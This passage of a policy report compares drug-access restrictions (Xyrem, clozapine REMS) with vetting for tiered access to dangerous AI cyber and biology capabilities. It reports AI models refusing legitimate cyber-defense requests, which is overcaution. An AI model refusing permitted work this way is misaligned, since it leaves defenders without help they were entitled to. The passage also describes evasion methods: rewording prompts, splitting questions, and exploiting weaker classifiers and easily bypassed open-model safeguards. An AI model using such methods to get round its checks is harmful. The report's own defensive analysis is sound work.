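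Stopping impostors takes different measures. The wheelchair schemes often supplied a real doctor's signature, so a second document is weak evidence if the applicant chose who wrote it. The reviewer should choose whom to contact, for example by calling a past client at a number the reviewer found independently. After approval, the company can compare a user's targets with the systems the user has permission to test, much as HHS OIG compared suppliers' claims with doctors' notes.

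Companies also need to consider how their checks burden honest applicants. A two-person firm may give up on a form that takes three weeks to complete, while a well-funded criminal group can assign someone to it full time. A demanding process could then leave the company with fewer applicants and a larger share of impostors among them, even if its reviewers never make a mistake.

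## Sodium oxybate and clozapine: restricted access to dangerous drugs

Medicare tightened its rules for power wheelchairs because of fraud. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts some drugs because they can kill people, including people other than the patient. A wrong approval can cause physical harm and a wrong denial can leave a sick person untreated, so these drugs are a closer comparison for AI access than most of what insurers review.

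FDA sets the restrictions through a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of safety rules attached to a drug's approval. Congress created these programs in 2007. Some only require the manufacturer to send out warnings. Stricter ones include "elements to assure safe use," such as certified pharmacies or a laboratory test before each refill. *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* reports that 51 of the 61 active programs are of the stricter kind. FDA approves each program, but the manufacturer usually proposes and runs it.

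### How a bottle of Xyrem reaches a patient

Sodium oxybate, which Jazz Pharmaceuticals sells as Xyrem, treats narcolepsy, a disease that causes extreme daytime sleepiness and, in many patients, sudden attacks of muscle weakness. The drug is a form of GHB, which rapists have used to sedate their victims. GHB works quickly and can erase the victim's memory of the assault. An overdose, especially with alcohol, can stop a person's breathing.

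Strunc, Black and colleagues (2021), in *The Xyrem® (Sodium Oxybate) Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Program*, describe the controls:

1. The doctor reads the safety material, agrees to the rules and enrolls.
2. The doctor explains the risks to the patient, and both sign a form that enrolls the patient.
3. The doctor sends the prescription to the only pharmacy in the country that dispenses Xyrem. The pharmacy checks the doctor's license and makes sure that the patient is enrolled and has no other active prescription for the drug.
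4. A pharmacist counsels the patient before the first shipment.
5. The pharmacy ships up to 90 days' supply to an address it has confirmed. An adult must sign for the package, and the pharmacy tracks its delivery.
6. If a patient asks for an early refill or reports a lost bottle, the pharmacist must file a report, look at the patient's earlier reports and contact the doctor.

The pharmacy keeps all of this in one database. In 2017, 2,293 patients had more than one prescriber, which can be a sign that someone is collecting extra supplies. None of them received overlapping prescriptions.

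### Abuse, diversion and unreported deaths

Strunc and colleagues analyzed a year of the program's records, ending in December 2017. The pharmacy sent 146,426 shipments to 17,037 patients, and 13 shipments were lost and never recovered. The pharmacy also contacted doctors 396 times about suspected problems, including possible diversion, meaning that the drug may have gone to someone other than the patient. That count includes reports of stolen medicine.

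| Suspected problem | Times the pharmacy contacted a doctor | Doctor approved the shipment | Doctor refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 31 | 12 | 13 |
| Misuse | 343 | 264 | 17 |
| Diversion | 22 | 15 | 2 |

These numbers are low, but Jazz had an interest in them and funded the study. Five of the seven authors were current or former Jazz employees, and the other two had received money from the company. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much abuse the program prevented.

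The pharmacy can count only what it notices or what someone reports. A patient who orders on schedule and gives a few doses to a friend leaves no trace in the database. A victim who remembers nothing may never report an assault, and a victim who does report one may not know whether the drug came from a pharmacy or a street dealer. The RADARS System, which monitors drug abuse, found 3,871 poison center cases filed under the code for oxybate and none in its own drug diversion program. The poison center code may include illegal GHB, so the cases can't be attributed to Xyrem, but the difference shows how much the count depends on the data source.

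Even when the pharmacy knew of harm, FDA didn't always hear about it. In a warning letter to Jazz, FDA (2011) listed 74 reports of serious, unexpected side effects from 2003 to 2010 that the company hadn't submitted within the required 15 days. All ten examples in the letter were deaths. Jazz replied that the pharmacy had held the reports and that it had learned of them only in April 2011. FDA answered that Jazz was responsible because the pharmacy was working for it. Jazz admitted that it had lacked a procedure for checking whether the pharmacy passed on such reports, although FDA had cited it for similar failures in 2007.

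The reports don't prove that Xyrem caused the deaths, but they undermine early claims about the drug's safety. *Safety overview of postmarketing and clinical experience of sodium oxybate (Xyrem)*, by Wang, Swick and colleagues, covers abuse and other problems up to March 2008, when some of these reports were still missing from FDA's files. According to ReachMD, a medical education company, the same researchers published additional data in 2011 to correct their earlier figures.

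Signed forms didn't guarantee that doctors understood the drug either. Every prescriber had confirmed reading the safety material, but 22% of those surveyed failed to identify coma and death as risks of the drug. Only 121 of the 5,985 prescribers invited took part, so the exact share among all prescribers is uncertain.

The controls also burden honest patients. In one year, 1,198 patients, about 7%, lost their enrollment because their doctor had left the program, usually after moving or retiring. They could return once they found another certified doctor. For *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (2022), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 63 people about four restricted drugs, including sodium oxybate. The programs reassured some of them, but many had trouble getting their medicine or worried about who could see their data.

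### The patent on the distribution system

*Decision to waive the requirement for a single, shared system REMS* (Sharp, 2017), an FDA memo, describes how Jazz changed its mind about whether the single pharmacy was necessary. In August 2009 Jazz asked FDA to let several pharmacies dispense Xyrem, because the existing arrangement "imposes numerous impediments to patient access." In early 2011 it dropped the proposal. By then a competitor had applied to sell a generic version, and Jazz had listed patents on its distribution system in the Orange Book, FDA's register of drug patents.

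FDA had come to agree with Jazz's 2009 position. It told the company in 2012 that any pharmacy able to meet the requirements could dispense the drug safely, and in 2013 it ordered Jazz to drop the single-pharmacy rule. Jazz appealed, arguing that the change would put patients at risk. The company had also told investors that changes to the program might weaken its patents' protection against generic competitors. In 2015 FDA gave up and approved the rule, mainly to end a dispute that was consuming its staff's time. It noted that no other REMS limited a drug to one pharmacy.

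Generic makers were supposed to share a safety program with Jazz, but they wanted one vote per company, and Jazz wanted decisions by consensus until the program was running. FDA had no effective way to force an agreement. In January 2017 it let the generic makers run a separate program with several pharmacies, whose computers would check enrollment before each sale. The pharmacies also had to ask Jazz's pharmacy whether the patient had an active Xyrem prescription or had been expelled for suspected abuse. FDA expected this program to be just as safe because a similar system already worked for fentanyl products.

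The generic makers had FDA's permission but still faced Jazz's patents. Under a 2017 settlement, Hikma could sell its version from 2023. It would use Jazz's distribution system and pay Jazz a royalty, PYMNTS reports. Buyers sued, alleging that Jazz had paid to delay competition and had used the single pharmacy in the scheme. Jazz agreed to pay $145 million and Hikma $50 million, and a judge gave the settlements final approval in October 2025 (MLex, 2025, *Jazz, Hikma, class plaintiffs get final settlement nod*). Jazz denied wrongdoing (Choudhury, 2025, *Jazz Pharma to Pay $145 Million to Settle Narcolepsy Drug Antitrust Case*).

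Another competitor, Avadel, had developed its own version of the drug. Jazz sued Avadel over a distribution patent listed in the Orange Book, and the suit automatically blocked the FDA's final approval for up to 30 months. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, told the court that such patents don't belong in the Orange Book. "Leveraging distribution safeguards to hinder competition was never what Congress intended," it wrote, as quoted in RAPS's *FTC files amicus brief challenging REMS patent*. According to FDLI's *Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Avadel CNS Pharmaceuticals, LLC* (2023), a federal appeals court ordered Jazz to remove the patent in February 2023 because it covered a system and not a way of using the drug.

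Jazz's safety argument for a single pharmacy could have been right even though the company profited from it. One database is simpler than several linked ones, and FDA had accepted the single pharmacy in 2002. But Jazz had said in 2009 that more pharmacies would improve access without making patients less safe, and its representative conceded during the appeal that two or more might work.

### Clozapine's blood tests

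Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs haven't helped. It can also cause severe neutropenia, an occasionally fatal shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Patients had blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks, then monthly. Under the REMS, doctors had to report the results before a pharmacy could dispense the drug, so a patient with healthy blood might have to wait because a result hadn't arrived.

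On November 15, 2021, the manufacturers moved the program to a new system. Doctors and pharmacies had to certify again, and doctors had to re-enroll their patients. Many doctors and pharmacies couldn't complete the process or get through to the call center, and some patients couldn't get their medicine. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring on a severe relapse. Within days, FDA told pharmacists they could dispense the drug without the system's authorization.

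Clozapine was already underused. MedPath's *FDA Eliminates Pharmacist Blood Test Verification Requirement for Clozapine Dispensing* cites experts at Johns Hopkins who think up to 30% of people with schizophrenia could benefit from it. Estimates of use in the United States are usually around 5%. The REMS can't explain the whole gap, because the drug has other serious side effects, many psychiatrists have little experience with it, and some patients dislike frequent blood tests whether or not anyone reports the results.

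In November 2024 FDA's advisers concluded that the clozapine REMS program was no longer necessary and might be keeping patients from treatment, according to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Officially Removes REMS Requirement for Clozapine*. FDA stopped enforcing the program in February 2025 and formally ended it on June 13. FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) still recommends the same blood tests, and the warning remains on the label, but a missing result no longer blocks a refill.

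Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) credits a long advocacy campaign for the program's elimination. The law requires little regular review. According to RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, FDA must ask its advisers about at least one of the stricter programs at least once a year. At one a year, reviewing 51 programs would take 51 years.

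### Tracking, profit and expiry dates in AI access

The Xyrem program shows that a seller can closely track a dangerous product when about 17,000 patients and 4,500 doctors are involved. Far more people need strong cyber tools, so this kind of control suits only the highest access tiers. An AI company can monitor use more closely than the pharmacy can, since it can log every request. But it can't track a finished exploit once a user copies it to another computer, just as the pharmacy can't track the bottle after delivery.

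Records are useful only if someone reads them and reports what they find. Jazz's contract required its pharmacy to report, but that wasn't enough to ensure it did. OpenAI's security partners use its models on behalf of clients, so a partner may be the first to notice misuse. OpenAI should check that partners report it, for instance by comparing a sample of their incident records with the reports it has received.

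OpenAI and Anthropic could also copy the check that the Xyrem and generic pharmacies make with each other. Before approving someone for a tier that permits attack code, each company could ask whether the other had expelled that person for misuse. They should share only confirmed misuse and let the person contest it. Otherwise, a mistake like OpenAI's verification fault could shut an honest tester out of both companies' programs.

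The firms in Medicare's WISeR pilot earn money by refusing requests, while Jazz stood to gain by being the only company that could deliver sodium oxybate. AI companies could profit from restricted access in a similar way to Jazz. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security tools, and a startup that wants to build a rival tool on their best models needs their approval. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason for rejecting products that let customers write their own prompts, but the rule could also protect its own products from competition. An outside reviewer should check any refusal that affects a competitor, and the company should have to apply the same safety rule to its own products.

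Every restriction should also have a review date. Anthropic and OpenAI could review each blocked ability every six months and publish how much misuse the block had caught, how many honest users it had turned away, and whether models that anyone can download already offered the same help. Blocks on most routine security work should lapse unless the evidence supports keeping them, but blocks on abilities that could help someone kill many people should stay unless the evidence supports lifting them.

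If a company lifts a block, it should keep monitoring. When FDA ended the clozapine program, it also ended the routine reporting of blood tests, so the agency must now rely on doctors' reports to learn whether severe cases are increasing.

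## How far the medical record applies to dangerous AI capabilities

A stolen bottle of Xyrem can harm a few people, while one wrongly approved AI user could harm thousands. Someone reviewing requests for AI access should therefore be much surer of an applicant than an insurer needs to be of a patient.

### How sure a reviewer needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant would misuse the access. *B* is the value lost if the company refuses an honest applicant, and *H* is the harm if it approves a malicious one. On average, approving the applicant costs *p* × *H* and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Approval is the more expensive choice, and the company should refuse, when

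*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The table applies this rule to different amounts of harm. The last column assumes that 0.1% of applicants are malicious.

| Harm of a wrong approval | Refuse if the probability of misuse exceeds | Evidence an applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *B* | 91% | None |
| Equal to *B* | 50% | None |
| 100 times *B* | 1% | None |
| 10,000 times *B* | 0.01% | Must lower the odds of misuse tenfold |
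| 1,000,000 times *B* | 0.0001% | Must lower the odds of misuse a thousandfold |

Insurers should be very sure that care is unnecessary before they deny many of the requests they receive. If a missed diagnosis would harm a 91-year-old ten times as much as paying for a useless $297 scan would harm the insurer, the insurer should pay unless it is at least 91% sure that the scan is unnecessary. Refusing a request to write attack code requires much less certainty, which supports the AI companies' decision to block that work by default and make people apply for access.

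Evidence lowers the odds that an applicant is an impostor tenfold if honest applicants are ten times as likely as impostors to be able to supply it. In the invented figures for small testing firms, 66% of honest firms and 6% of impostors met all four requirements, which is just enough for a tenfold reduction. Accepting any three of the four lowers the odds only threefold. A call to a past client lowers them 18-fold, because 90% of honest firms and 5% of impostors pass.

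Nobody has measured *B* or *H* for AI access, and critics of strict vetting can fairly argue that *B* is larger than it looks, because it includes attacks that the refused testers would have prevented. If one refused tester in every 1,000 would have prevented an attack as bad as the one the company fears, *B* is at least a thousandth of *H*. The threshold is then about 0.1%, and an average applicant would need almost no evidence. But another tester may well find the flaw behind such an attack, and software owners already have far more reported flaws than they have fixed. The ratio of *B* to *H* probably differs between tiers, so each tier needs its own threshold.

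### When most refusals are wrong

Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It refuses 5,085 people, only 90 of them malicious, and admits the other ten malicious applicants. About 98% of the refusals are wrong, compared with the 13% auditors estimated for Medicare Advantage.

Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. The check turns away about 55 honest people for each malicious one it stops. This is worthwhile if a malicious user would do 10,000 times as much harm as refusing an honest person does.

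At that level of harm, the check is too lenient. The table compares it with three other policies, including one that adds the call to a past client. The last column is the value of honest users' access minus the harm from malicious users, in multiples of *B*.

| Policy | Honest applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 100 | −900,100 |
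| Refuse everyone | 99,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Check only | 4,995 | 10 | −5,095 |
| Check, then call a client | About 14,500 | 0.5 on average | About +80,400 |

Adding the call gives by far the best result, even though it nearly triples the number of wrong denials. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the calculation assumes the check and the call make independent mistakes, whereas a careful impostor might get past both.

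An AI company therefore shouldn't aim to match an insurer's share of wrong denials. It should publish both the share of its refusals that are wrong and the share of honest applicants it refuses, which is 5% with the check alone, because the first figure would look scandalous by itself.

The same arithmetic strengthens the case for fast appeals, because 98 of every 100 people the check refuses are honest. Slow appeals add no security, since everyone refused stays blocked until the company decides.

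Fast appeals would still have to be strict. About 1.8% of the refused applicants are malicious, compared with 0.1% of all applicants, so their evidence would have to lower the odds of misuse about 180-fold. The call alone wouldn't do that. If the company also interviewed applicants about the job that the client confirmed, and the interview worked as well as the call, the two together would lower the odds 324-fold. About 4,000 of the 4,995 honest people would get in, along with 0.2 malicious ones on average. At an hour per case, three full-time reviewers could handle all 5,085 appeals in a year.

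### Adversaries who adapt

A check that stops 90% of malicious applicants this year may stop far fewer next year, because an attacker who fails can study the check and try again. A patient's back problem, by contrast, doesn't change when the insurer rewrites its policy.

Medical necessity review has faced more adversaries than that contrast suggests. Wheelchair fraudsters used Medicare's records to find out which bills it would pay. But they had to send many bills to make money, which creates a pattern that an auditor can find, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one approval. Medicare's experience with finding fraud in billing patterns is therefore a poor guide to AI access, but its experience with checking a supplier's statements against someone else's records is a good one.

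Tiered access is vulnerable to repeated applications. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If each check has an independent 10% chance of missing an impostor, an impostor who applies ten times has a 65% chance of getting in. The company should keep earlier applications on file and ask what has changed, as an insurer's appeal reviewer would.

Attackers can also reword their prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an officially approved cyber defense competition. The AI models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" but 11.2% of similar prompts without them, and the effect persisted when users stated that they had authorization. An attacker can avoid those words, but a defender in a hurry will probably use them because they are normal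 terms for the job. The models were right not to rely on a claim of authorization that anyone could type, but they had no way to check it.

### Research proposals for verified access

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving the system that missing information. Its example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize, which might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several harmless-looking ones, so a filter that judges each question by its content will refuse some honest people and still help some attackers.

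Wybitul's system would work in four steps:

1. The company and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk.
2. They decide what proof a user needs for each category. In biology, basic facts might need none, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and the question about surface proteins a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model answers, the system works out which category the answer belongs to and looks up whether the user has the right proof.
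4. If not, the system refuses and names the proof that would unlock the answer. If it is unsure of the category, it may answer but log the exchange for review.

This is closer to a Texas gold card, which covers one service, than to OpenAI's Daybreak, where one approval loosens the rules for many kinds of request. Refused users would also get a specific reason, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises applicants.

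Wybitul discusses three ways to build the third step. A company could train a separate model for each level of access, but it might need dozens of them. It could use an outside classifier, as companies already do, but classifiers are often weaker than the models they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference. Or it could store each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own module inside the model and check the user's authorization whenever a module switches on. An attacker who kept the module from switching on would also lose access to the knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these methods for this purpose when Wybitul wrote.

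The burden on ordinary users looks small. An identity check costs less than $2. Wybitul estimates that even demanding proof for every question about the biology of pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The estimate comes from searching the topics of a million conversations with Claude for words such as "virus" and "genom". But those conversations came from the free and Pro versions, and professional biologists who use Claude through other products probably ask such questions more often. The burden would also fall mostly on a small group of people, many of them doing the research that the company wants to help.

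Wybitul argues that requiring proof only for requests the model now refuses can't make honest users worse off. That's true, but a wrongly approved attacker would get an answer that the blanket refusal would have prevented. Wybitul replies that the company can make its checks strict enough to deter the "overwhelming majority" of adversaries. The table of policies shows that stopping 90% of adversaries is not quite enough if misuse would do 10,000 times the harm of a refusal.

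More recent proposals deal with parts of this problem. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends keeping its most dangerous category of material out of training and refusing it to everyone except researchers who check that the filtering worked. Verified scientists whose institutions supervise them could see a second category, with limits on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. *BioTIER* also notes that scientists might share their logins, impostors might fake credentials, institutions supervise with varying care, and intent is harder to verify than identity. The last obstacle is the most serious, because a biosafety certificate shows that its holder can handle a pathogen but reveals little about what they want to do with it.

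*CyberDualEval* (2026) divides a cybersecurity task into three phases. A model should always help analyze a flaw and always refuse to build a full exploit. Whether it should write a proof of concept depends on how easily someone could turn the flaw into a weapon and on which of five settings the company chooses. The model refuses every proof of concept at the strictest setting, and only those for the more dangerous flaws at the middle one. A company could assign a different setting to each tier, although a red team would still need an exception to get full exploits.

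*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let anyone use modest models and require registration, identity checks and monitoring for more capable ones, so that an identifiable person is accountable for their use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) would add review by the user's institution and screening by suppliers of materials and synthetic DNA, who can refuse an order even if the AI company has trusted the wrong person.

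### Watching what approved users do

The best argument for approving people on weaker evidence than the threshold seems to require is that an AI company can monitor what they do afterward. Suppose monitoring stops 90% of the harm that malicious users would otherwise cause. *H* then falls from 10,000 times *B* to 1,000 times, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the average applicant roughly meets it without supplying any evidence. Monitoring this effective has the same effect as a check that lowers the odds that an applicant is malicious tenfold.

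Monitoring that good would be hard to achieve, because a user can copy finished attack code to another computer and use it months later. An insurer can often recover a wrong payment, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital.

Monitoring would also flag mostly honest users, because malicious ones are rare. Suppose the check alone admits 94,905 honest users and ten malicious ones, and the monitoring system flags 1% of the honest users and 90% of the malicious ones. It would flag about 949 honest users and nine malicious ones. Since banning everyone flagged would be unfair and ignoring the flags would be reckless, the company could pause the most dangerous abilities on each flagged account and have a person review it within hours.

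Logging also creates risks. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests could enable surveillance and leaks, and suggests privacy-preserving tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which groups conversations by topic to study how people use Claude. That kind of overview helps less with finding one attacker. A penetration tester's logs may also describe flaws that the client hasn't fixed yet, which makes the logs worth stealing. Patients accept a similar risk when an insurer reads their medical records, but laws limit what the insurer may do with them, while a security firm has to rely mainly on the AI company's terms.

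### Patients' rights and users' contracts

The legal position of someone who is refused differs greatly between the two fields.

| | Patient whose private insurer refuses a scan | Applicant whom OpenAI or Anthropic refuses | Organization left out of the US government's partner list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | 15 days by law, 72 hours if urgent | Non-binding targets at Anthropic | None published |
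| Reasons | Specific and in writing | Not promised | Not promised |
| Independent review | Yes, and it binds the insurer | None | None |

Much of this difference is justified. A patient has paid premiums, so an insurer that wrongly refuses a scan breaks a promise the patient has paid for. A penetration tester who applies for Red Team Access has bought no such promise, and companies are generally free to refuse to sell a dangerous product. A right to sue might also push a company to approve doubtful applicants to avoid litigation.

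But very few companies make the strongest models, so a security firm that loses access can't easily buy an equivalent elsewhere, and its competitors may still have access. If the government refused the firm, it can't go to a different decision-maker.

Legal rights have also helped patients less than the table suggests. Few patients appeal, and after 12 years the patients in the Wit case still had no new decision on their treatment. The cheaper parts of the system, such as a deadline, written reasons and a second reviewer, would be more useful to an applicant than a lawsuit, and AI companies could put them into their terms of service. The two claims that survived in the UnitedHealth case rest on promises in the company's own policy documents, so a written promise can matter even where no statute gives a patient the right. For their promises to have that effect, AI companies would have to stop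 reserving every decision to their sole discretion.

The law also affects how cautious companies are. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposed filtering attack requests for most users and opening them to authorized security researchers, notes that developers might hesitate to do this without policymakers' explicit approval because they fear liability. The formula shows why. If a company would pay for 10% of the harm from a wrong approval but collects only 1% of the value to honest users in fees, its threshold would be 0.001%, ten times stricter than the 0.01% that suits society. Protecting companies from liability if they follow published vetting rules could narrow this gap, but complete protection would remove a good reason to be careful.

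*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that there are no binding rules for verifying who gets access to models and that cloud and computing providers check customers inconsistently. If one company checks carefully and its rival doesn't, impostors can go to the rival. Patients have much less freedom to switch, since most can't change insurers in the middle of an illness.

### Open-weight models and how long a restriction lasts

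Controls on Xyrem, a prescription form of GHB, don't stop anyone from buying GHB from a street dealer. Open-weight models pose a similar problem for controls on AI access because anyone can download and run them, and they keep getting better.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes one developer's attempt to limit the harm its model could do. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training before releasing it in October. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still far outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted a model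 better at this could download that one instead.

Removing training material also weakens the model for everyone, so a hospital's security team gets the same model as a criminal. Vetted access is supposed to avoid that, but it works only while the developer keeps control of the model.

Open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took each open model's score on an index of general ability and counted the days since a public closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

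In hacking, the gap seems to be longer. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, but considers the network results weaker evidence because there were few networks. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, estimated a similar gap for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

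Anthropic's own experience fits these estimates. In late September, less than six months after the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models with similar abilities "have now arrived." In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards on the open models it tested were barely an obstacle.

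Z.ai also tried a short restriction, giving selected security partners access and holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Two weeks may be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but it is much too short for the hospitals and local utilities that take months to install updates.

Some people conclude that vetting honest users is pointless if criminals can download a comparable model half a year later. Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. But Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers move faster, since a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

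In the formula, *H* counts only the extra harm that access would make possible, so it falls when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. *B* falls too if the honest tester can also download the model. When both are close to zero, vetting is no longer worthwhile and the company should drop it for that ability. Before then, *H* may fall faster than *B*, because some clients won't let a tester use a model from an unfamiliar developer, a restriction criminals don't face. If *H* fell from 10,000 to 1,000 times *B*, the average applicant would need almost no evidence.

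New closed models keep arriving, however, and open models always lack their strongest abilities. Half a year of restriction is valuable if defenders use it to find and fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

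Slow vetting also does more harm when a restriction is useful only for a short time. If that time is six months, an honest firm that waits three weeks for approval loses about a ninth of it. If the firm had to appeal and the appeal took 90 days, as a patient's can, it would lose half. Insurance deadlines are therefore a poor model for AI access, and appeals should take days.

Half a year gives much less protection in biology. A software company can release a fix in weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. Substitutes already exist in biology too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools do one specialized job, such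 as designing proteins, so they don't replace a general model that can explain a laboratory procedure and correct a user's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic still have good reason to vet users strictly for that kind of help, even if an open-weight model might offer it within a year.
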